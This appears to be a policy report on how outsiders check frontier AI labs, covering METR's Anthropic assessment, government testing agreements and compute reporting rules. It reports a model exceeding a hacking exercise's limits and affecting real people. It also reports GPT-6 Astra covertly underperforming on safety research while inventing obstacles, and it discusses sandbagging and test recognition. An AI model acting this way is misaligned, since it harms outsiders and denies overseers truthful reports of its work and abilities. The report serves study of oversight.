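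Staff also answered informal Slack polls by clicking on emojis, reporting on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In July, METR researcher Kwa (2026) had started from a firmer figure, Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa entered this into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. However, the calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and others at METR disagreed with it.

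METR's estimate for the company is much lower than the staff's estimates for themselves, partly because faster coding does not shorten the wait for chips.

METR found that AI working without human help was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life". It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year. The value of that second finding depends on how thoroughly METR looked for bottlenecks, and Anthropic redacted that analysis.

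### The August risk report and its private version

Shortly after METR's work began, Anthropic had itself publicly reported a significant gain in research speed from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The claim appeared in its August risk report, which covered the period up to July 15. A factor of 2 is also Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

METR read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

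The public sentence was a defensible report of Anthropic's best guess, but it was misleading because most readers would take "not yet" to mean that the company had some way to go. An official deciding whether to ask for stronger safeguards would have wanted to know that Anthropic's estimate was almost two and that the company thought it might already have passed two. Anthropic could have included both facts without revealing anything about its methods.

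In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After reading the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the company appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

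METR's November estimate and Anthropic's August sentence both involve a factor of about two, but they use different baselines, so the estimate does not prove the sentence wrong. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) makes clear that Anthropic compared its research with what it would have been without AI. METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress from March 2024 to October 2025, when researchers already had some help from AI. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, its contribution since then is a factor of about 1.8, below two. A regulator who sets a threshold for accelerated research would have to specify the baseline, or a company could choose whichever comparison gave the lower number.

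METR had found a different problem with Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In that report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not support it.

Many of the problems were in a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected that the survey had too few participants, poorly framed questions and answer options that were too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at judging the effect of AI on their own work. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", which matters more in a small survey. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially, and so add to the risk, well before it could do the research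 alone.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because it had tested Opus 4.6 itself and because nobody had publicly reported, since the model's release, that it had automated a key field of research. The lack of such reports was evidence only because Opus 4.6 had been released. For an unreleased model like Model 2, METR would have had to rely on its own tests and whatever Anthropic showed it.

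The review was also behind Anthropic's models when METR published it on May 8. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, which is stronger than any model the review covered. There was also a delay with the August report, which described Anthropic's models as of July 15. METR's review of the report's section on automated research came out 113 days after that date. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, it made more progress in those 113 days than it would previously have made in seven months.

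### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR could share its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of how fast the company's algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, and wrote that readers had to depend on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

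METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure what to make of it. Publishing all the evidence would have let other experts interpret it themselves and perhaps find mistakes in METR's interpretations, but it would not have ended the argument.

Anthropic said it aimed to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, acknowledged that withholding this information made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to move faster. He also wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

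The reason is plausible. A list of the most successful research methods would save a competitor many failed experiments, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for slower progress across the industry. But the better a piece of evidence explains why Anthropic is speeding up, the stronger the case for removing it, because it could also help others speed up. This rule will therefore tend to remove the evidence that readers most need. METR reported far less redaction of important evidence in the pilot, which dealt mainly with whether companies could control their agents, perhaps because evidence about control is worth less to competitors.

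METR's earlier reviews handled redactions differently. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR its risk report both with and without the redactions, and METR judged them justified. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (May 2026) noted that the February report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to omit it. In November, METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it. A regulator could ask for evaluators to receive both versions every time, since an evaluator who has seen both can at least say whether the redactions go further than the stated reason requires.

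Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also withdrew METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject, so Anthropic was not suppressing a finding, though it may have had a fair idea of what METR would find.

The missing check means that this assessment does not independently confirm Anthropic's published figure for how it allocates computing power. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* names this allocation as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development. Anthropic published a snapshot of its numbers there and said that outside evaluators would monitor such measures in future. How a company allocates its chips is also one of the few facts that could show whether it is keeping a promise to slow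 down. METR could at least tell the public that the check had been planned, whereas a company that left the pilot early could have kept even that from the public.

### How far METR can act as a check

Several weeks before the assessment came out, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacked the independence, staff and authority for the job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that financial auditing rules would disqualify people with such connections.

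In the November assessment, for example, one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. Disclosure helps readers, but the problem remains that AI companies often want to hire the people best able to assess them.

METR published some things that Anthropic might have preferred to keep private, including the scale of the redactions and the possibility that the July models had crossed a threshold. This is some evidence of METR's independence. The main finding, that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, is weaker evidence because it may have suited the company. It came out two weeks before Anthropic's shares went on sale, and investors could easily have taken it as good news.

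Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. Anthropic granted METR's access and could refuse a request, drop a topic or decline to invite METR back. Bot Mutiny reports METR's acknowledgement that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. After its 2025 review, METR also said it did not expect its methods to work against a developer trying to game them. The 2026 assessment was much deeper, but it still relied on records that Anthropic supplied.

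Sharing confidential evidence with more people creates security risks. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organisation that holds secrets from several AI companies is an obvious target, and a government office that received the same material would become one too.

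Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4, saying that public disclosure could help other developers. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that this was a reason not to publish the material but did not prevent Anthropic from showing it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

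## Government testing agreements in the United States and Britain

A government tester has some advantages over METR. It can handle classified information, does not need donations, and can call on intelligence agencies that know how real attackers work. But the American and British testers depend on the companies' consent almost as much as METR does.

### From the 2024 agreements to CAISI

On August 29, 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive "major new models" before and after their public release. It would study their abilities and risks, and suggest safety improvements in close collaboration with its British counterpart. The announcement included no minimum testing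 time or commitment to publish results. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memoranda of understanding, which are not legally binding.

The Trump administration turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On May 5, 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic continued under updated memoranda, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

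NIST's 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, states that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. A model with its safeguards on may refuse a dangerous task, and testers can't tell from the refusal whether it could have done the task. Experts from other agencies can join the tests, which can take place in classified facilities. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models "that remain unreleased".

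The public learns very little from this testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for public transparency about the tests. CAISI published some of its findings for a time but then stopped, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

### The British institute

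Rishi Sunak's government set up what is now the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023. Leading companies let it test their models before release, but only voluntarily (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute publishes some of its results, including those for Mythos Preview, so outsiders can read what it tested and judge how hard the tests were.

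The institute has also published results that embarrassed both itself and a developer. On August 4, 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the limits of a hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes the setup. The model, running without the cyber safeguards Anthropic puts on models for general release, had to retrieve hidden data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, which was standard practice there at the time.

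The institute no longer gives models internet access during tests. This makes testing safer but may make it less informative, since a real attacker's model would have internet access. Testers of stronger models will face this choice more often, and a tester who takes every precaution may measure a weaker system than the one the developer's own staff use.

### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

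On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Trump had revoked the previous administration's 2023 order on AI, which required some companies to report to the government. The new order instead gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework.

Under the order, agencies first build a classified set of tests for hacking ability and choose a threshold. A developer can then ask whether a model "under development" exceeds the threshold, and the director of the NSA decides. If the director decides that it does, the model becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and the government helps choose those partners.

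Thirty days is a maximum, so a company that offered two days would still comply with the order. The period also ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which may be long before the public does. The definition covers only hacking, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at biology or at automating AI research would not count. The framework therefore cannot be used to check most claims that a model is not dangerously strong.

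The order calls for protections against leaks, theft by insiders and misuse of a company's intellectual property. It provides for the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but does not provide for publishing them.

A White House official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. The framework itself was not classified, but the White House would not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

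Some of the policy's contents leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said it would not apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download. This exemption is odd for unreleased models, because no model has open weights until its developer publishes them. Before release, the exemption can rest only on what the developer says it plans to do.

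In September more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its framework for testing AI models. They complained that the largest companies had seen the rules while smaller and open-source developers mostly had not (Stan 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

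Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, tried to get the framework through a freedom-of-information request and a lawsuit. The White House science office quickly released 132 pages but redacted nearly everything. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in the pages except that two senior officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, called the secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and said the group would continue the lawsuit.

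The government has a good reason to keep its test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train its model to do well or badly on them. Keeping a threshold secret also makes it harder for a developer to aim just below it. But the government could describe its procedure without helping anyone to cheat, including how long it usually tests a model, whether it ever sees the final version, and what it does when a company refuses.

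Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation. It suggests bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have defence contracts and secure buildings and take no money from the developers. This would take some extra time, but the NSA would get a second opinion without publishing anything.

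### American tests first

The 2024 agreements envisaged American and British testers working together, but in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British institute until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on September 24, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models.

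Anthropic had already withheld one model, Mythos 5.1, from the UK AI Security Institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said that only US organisations could use the model for now, and that it was working with the US government to widen access. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra in the same week.

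The request also affected ordinary commercial models. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, names Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on September 22. The British can still test the public versions of such models, although they may have to do so after release and with the safeguards on.

Letting one government test first can leave the other with almost no time. Suppose a company finishes a model 35 days before its planned launch. If the US takes its full 30 days, the British institute has five days left, while METR needs at least a week for its time-horizon measurement alone. The company could delay the launch, but it has no obligation to Britain to do so.

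The British still had some access to OpenAI's models after the request. On December 1 the institute published tests of GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with their safeguards off, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026). Removing safeguards normally takes the developer's help, so OpenAI was evidently still cooperating.

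The loss is greater for the public than for the US government, because only the British tester now publishes. Comparing two separate tests of the same model can also reveal mistakes in either one, which is not possible with a single classified test.

### Models that a company never plans to release

All these arrangements are designed for models that will be released to someone outside the company. The 2024 agreements covered models before and after "public release", and the 2026 agreements cover models "before they are publicly available". British testing also takes place before release. Some of the models CAISI has tested were unreleased in May 2026, but NIST did not say whether their developers planned to release them.

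Executive Order 14409 comes closest to covering models that developers keep in-house. A developer can ask the government to classify any model under development, even one without a release date. But the 30-day access period counts back from the date the developer plans to give the model to trusted partners. If the developer has no plan to share it, the order provides for no access. The unpublished framework might fill this gap, although it would still be voluntary.

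No public agreement obliges a company to hand over a model that it intends to keep for itself. A company could do so voluntarily, and one may have already, but a regulator could not count on it, especially if the company had something to hide.

A company that declines to take part faces no formal consequences. The memoranda are not binding, and Executive Order 14409 rules out using its framework to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers stay out. When Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 for testing in Britain, the Cabinet Office said only that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with the company.

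The US government has other ways to pressure a company, however. In June a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of government-approved partners. Gold's *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* cites a source who said both sides considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI agreed to the request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

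The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* later reported that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the lists of partners in their cybersecurity programmes. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

A company with a product to sell has strong reasons to cooperate with "voluntary" testing, because the government could delay the launch or cut off customers. These reasons are much weaker for a model that the company uses only in its own research. If anything, strict controls on sharing strong models give companies more reason to keep them in-house.

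### Access, time and money

Government testers have had good access to some models, but mostly not to the companies' records. METR's two assessments, by contrast, relied heavily on internal information.

| Tester and subject | What the tester could use | Time or amount of testing |
|---|---|---|
| British institute, Claude Mythos Preview | The model, on practice systems | 10 attempts at The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens each |
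| British institute, Claude Mythos 5 | The model without its usual cyber safeguards, with internet access | 43 runs |
| CAISI, several developers | Models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
| US agencies, under Executive Order 14409 | Covered frontier models, if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days per model |
| METR, four companies | The most capable internal models, their raw chains of thought and non-public company information | February and March 2026 |
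| METR, Anthropic | Internal records and interviews, but not the unreleased models | 11 weeks, with about 2.5 full-time staff |

Thirty days is enough time to run many tests of a model's hacking ability, but it would not be enough for an assessment like METR's at Anthropic. To learn whether AI was speeding up a company's research, a government would need more time and access to the company's records.

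CAISI also has little money. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. If CAISI completed its 40 evaluations in the 20 months after the first agreements, it averaged two a month. At that rate, spending its whole current budget on evaluations would allow about $400,000 for each. That would pay a couple of specialists for a year at ordinary salaries, but for far less of their time at AI company salaries.

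Running the model may be a small part of the expense of testing. The British institute's median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on its hardest simulated network was $168. People still have to build the network, watch the runs and check whether the model did what it appeared to do.

CAISI's independence is also in doubt. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings the industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, and as long as CAISI publishes nothing, outsiders will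 struggle to tell whether anyone has changed its conclusions.

### What a test can prove

A success is good evidence that a model has an ability, but the tester must check that the model got no accidental help. In the British institute's December tests, a setup error gave both Astra models more initial access than the testers intended, and both compromised the network in every completed run. The result still shows great skill, since GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, but it does not show whether the Astra models would have done as well with only the intended access.

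A failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if elicitation was thorough and neither the developer nor the model was sandbagging. To be thorough, testers try different instructions, give the model suitable software tools, let it work for longer and allow it more attempts. They may also train it briefly on similar tasks. If the score is still rising as they put in more effort, as it was when Mythos Preview reached its token limit, they have found only a minimum for the model's ability. If the score has levelled off, more effort of the same kind would probably not help much, though a better tool or a cleverer instruction might still raise it.

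A developer that wanted a low score could supply an earlier snapshot of the model, set a tight limit on computing power or train the model to do badly on certain subjects. The US framework might give it a motive, because the government is involved in choosing a covered model's first users. There is no public evidence that any company has done this in a government test. If the model later goes on sale, the tester can catch this by repeating the test on the public version, but it can't make that comparison for a model that stays inside the company.

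A model can also underperform without its developer knowing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "models might have stronger covert capabilities than we believe" and that models may recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

OpenAI found a related problem in its own model GPT-6 Astra. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks and varied their stated purpose. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research, and about 16% when they were described as capabilities research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

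The tasks were matched, so the model was capable of scoring above 10%. A tester who used only the safety framing would have underestimated its ability by more than a third. Its full ability may be higher than 16%.

OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work. The company thought it would arguably have been right for the model to openly refuse many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. A refusal would also have been much easier for testers to handle, because they can see it, while a deliberately poor attempt looks the same as an honest failure.

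This result shows that a model's score can depend on the purpose it infers for the work, and a test of dangerous abilities is the kind of work a model might have doubts about. The result did not come from such a test, however, and it does not show that GPT-6 Astra hides its hacking skill from governments. The British institute's results suggest that the model tried hard, at least on hacking.

Testers could also easily miss a gap of this size. They would need nearly 500 independent items under each framing to have an 80% chance of distinguishing 10% from 16% at the usual 5% significance level. The British institute's 43 runs with Mythos 5 would be far too few to detect such a gap, although they were enough to reveal behaviour that occurred in a fifth of them.

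The tester would also have to think of making the comparison. OpenAI's staff had a reason to look because, in their daily work, they had already seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company's automated monitors mostly missed this behaviour. An outside tester with a few weeks and no access to staff might never have heard about it.

OpenAI also looked back through the model's training and found that the gap had grown during reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for successful attempts, but it did not find the exact cause. A government tester could do the same if it received snapshots of the model from different stages of training. A sudden fall in a score between two snapshots would be a good reason to investigate. Neither of NIST's announcements mentions access to such snapshots.

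## The 2023 US executive order and what training-compute reports reveal

For about a year, the United States had a compulsory reporting scheme that covered models a company might never release. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023, tied the reporting duty to training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate that number before training begins, so officials could require a report without first knowing what the model could do. This partly solved the circular problem that Kwon and Casper describe, in which a regulator's powers depend on facts it cannot yet see.

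### What companies had to report

The order (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. These are large general-purpose models that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon.

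Companies had to describe their ongoing and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers, and state who owned and held the model's weights and how they protected those weights. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. Until NIST wrote guidance on such tests, the results had to include any tests related to biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

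Under the order, a company had to report the same information whether it planned to release a model or keep it in-house permanently. But the order required companies only to report test results, not to run tests, so a company that tested little would have had few results to report.

The order set interim thresholds, which the department later proposed to change.

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Proposed Commerce rule (2024) |
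|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train the model | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a training run |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Computing clusters | 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at peak, in one data centre, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | More than 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second at peak, with links faster than 300 gigabits per second, in one or more places |

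The biological threshold is a thousand times lower because a model of DNA or proteins can be far smaller than a chatbot and still help someone design a pathogen.

The Commerce Department began with a single survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security sent on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that the government would use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies answer, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024).

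In September 2024 the bureau proposed making the reports quarterly, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (Federal Register, 2024). A company would email the bureau about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. It would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions, 14 days to complete any incomplete answer and seven days to clarify any unclear one.

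After filing such a notice, a company with nothing further to report would have to affirm this in each of the next seven quarters, which would give investigators a written denial they could try to disprove. A company that had never filed a notice would not have to send the bureau any affirmation, so its silence could mean either that it had no large training run or that it was hiding one.

Under quarterly reporting, some runs would also end before the company had to answer questions about them. Suppose a company files its notice on April 15, decides on April 20 to train a new model, and starts on May 1. A 90-day run would end on July 30. The company's next notice would be due on July 15, and even if the bureau sent its questions the same day, the company would not have to answer until August 14.

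The bureau estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that answering would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. The estimate did not include the time the government would spend checking the answers.

Anthropic and OpenAI seemed willing to accept compulsory reporting, and neither objected to it as such. *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date* (Bullock, 2024) reports that Anthropic asked for notices twice a year instead of quarterly and for more time to answer. OpenAI wanted the bureau to collect only standardised information relevant to national security.

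The proposed rule never took effect. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after returning to office, which ended the reporting duty immediately, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development* explains that a follow-up order told agencies to find and reconsider what they had done under Biden's order. The proposal would have added a section 702.7 to the bureau's survey regulations, but in July 2026 they still ended at section 702.6 in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations.

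The duty ended just as models began to reach its main threshold. In 2024 the bureau had noted that 10<sup>26</sup> operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Epoch AI estimates that the first models above the threshold came out in early 2025. xAI finished the main training run for one of them, Grok 3, before the revocation and released the model four weeks afterward.

### Whether officials could have tested the reports

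Officials had strong legal powers to check what companies told them. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president inspect a company's "books, records, and other writings, premises or property" and take sworn testimony. If a company defies a subpoena, a federal court can order it to comply and punish it for contempt. The president had delegated these powers to the Commerce Department, which passed them to the bureau. The bureau could therefore have demanded training logs, chip invoices and electricity bills, questioned engineers under oath and visited data centres.

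Before using these powers, an official must define the scope and purpose of the inquiry, and the government must make sure that no responsible agency already has adequate data. A company can keep its original records on site if it supplies sworn copies. Wilful refusal carries a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for an AI company, but the executive who signed the answers would worry about prison. It is unclear whether the right to inspect "property" lets the government run its own tests on a model.

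The Bureau of Industry and Security's ordinary procedure relied much more on trust. Under its survey rules, a company official certifies that the answers are complete and correct "to the best of the person's knowledge". The bureau can return an incomplete answer and issue a subpoena if a company fails to comply, but it can detect a blank answer much more easily than a false one. The proposed AI rule added deadlines and follow-up questions but no routine inspections.

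The department did have a model for inspections in a programme under another part of the same Act, which lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders before those of other customers. The programme's compliance rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations (*15 C.F.R. Subpart J*), provide for "inspection authorizations", which oblige a company to let officials in.

There appears to be no public record of the bureau using a subpoena or an inspection to test an AI company's report. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025) noted that the public knew little about how the confidential exchanges worked. Since the law restricts disclosure of what companies submit, an inspection could have happened without outsiders knowing. That is unlikely, however, because Bullock found that presidents had mostly used section 705 for one-off studies of an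 industry, including a 1994 study of artificial intelligence.

Companies might also have challenged inspections in court. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that parts of the order exceeded the president's authority, because earlier presidents had used the Act for tangible shortages and production crises. Bullock replies that Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defence to include matters such as critical infrastructure, and that the Act does not forbid continuous surveys. His argument about surveys is stronger, because the Act's text on collecting information is very broad. Repeated inspections to check a company's safety tests would be a bigger departure from past practice, and a company with something to hide would have had more reason to sue.

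The Defense Production Act remained in force after the order was revoked. Most of its powers were due to expire on September 30, 2026, and a bill to extend them to 2031 cleared a House committee by 41 votes to 0 in April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 705 is worded to last two years longer than the Act. A president might therefore be able to demand the reports again without a new law, although a lapse in the Act would strengthen any legal challenge.

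### Two estimates of training compute

An inspector can estimate a model's training compute in two ways. One starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's weights. To process one token, the computer multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust each weight takes about four more. The proposed rule also counted a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, and only those weights count.

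The other estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic. Chips lose the rest while they wait for data or recover from failures.

Take a company that trains a model on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second at 16-bit precision, the usual format for training, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds:

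100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>

The run passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations after about 29 days. It would pass the biological threshold in 42 minutes. By the first formula, the full 90 days would be enough to train a model with a trillion active parameters on about 52 trillion tokens.

Whether the same cluster had to be reported could have depended on the numerical precision used to measure its speed, which the proposed rule did not specify. The H100's exact peak at 16-bit precision is 989 trillion operations per second, so 100,000 of them reach 9.89 × 10<sup>19</sup>, just below the 10<sup>20</sup> threshold for clusters. At 8-bit precision, which some developers also use for training, they run twice as fast and easily exceed the threshold. The owner could therefore have argued that the cluster was exempt, even though it could train a reportable model every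 month.

### Checking a report against chips, bills and power

If a company reports the model's size, its training data and the hardware, an inspector can check whether the two formulas agree. The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough figures for this check in its DeepSeek-V3 technical report (December 2024). V3 uses 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for the main training run, on chips with the same peak speed as the H100. Each chip must have done about 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, or 35% of its 16-bit peak, which is plausible. If DeepSeek had claimed a tenth of those hours, the chips would have had to run at three and a half times that peak, and the inspector would have known something was wrong.

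Consistent figures can still be false, because a company can invent all of them together. The inspector needs records from other people, such as the company that sold the chips, the cloud provider that rented them out or the electricity supplier. For the 90-day example, using round prices and assuming that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts once servers, networking and cooling are included, those records should look roughly like this:

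| Record | Expected figure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Chip invoices | 100,000 chips, or $2.5 billion at $25,000 each | What the chips did, and whether the company rented others |
| Cloud bills, if the company rents | 216 million chip-hours, or about $430 million at $2 an hour | Whether the chips trained a model or ran one |
| Electricity meter | About 300 gigawatt-hours | Which programs used the power |

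Biden's order would have given inspectors some evidence from companies other than the developer. The owner of a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power, even if another company trained models on it. The order also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. In both cases, a developer that wanted to hide a run would have needed another company to withhold information too.

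These records are most useful for showing how much computing a company could have done. Suppose the company in the example reports a single run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but the invoices and the meter show that its cluster could have done three times as much in the same quarter. The remaining time may have gone to customers, small experiments or a second model. Finding out which requires compute accounting, which means matching chip time to declared work.

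The estimate is also too rough to rule out a hidden model. At 30% utilisation the cluster would have done 2.3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, and at 50% it would have done 3.9 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The difference is larger than the reporting threshold. An inspector with a subpoena can narrow this range by reading the chips' logs, but outsiders who work from satellite images and power estimates don't have access to them.

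### Why compute is weak evidence of ability

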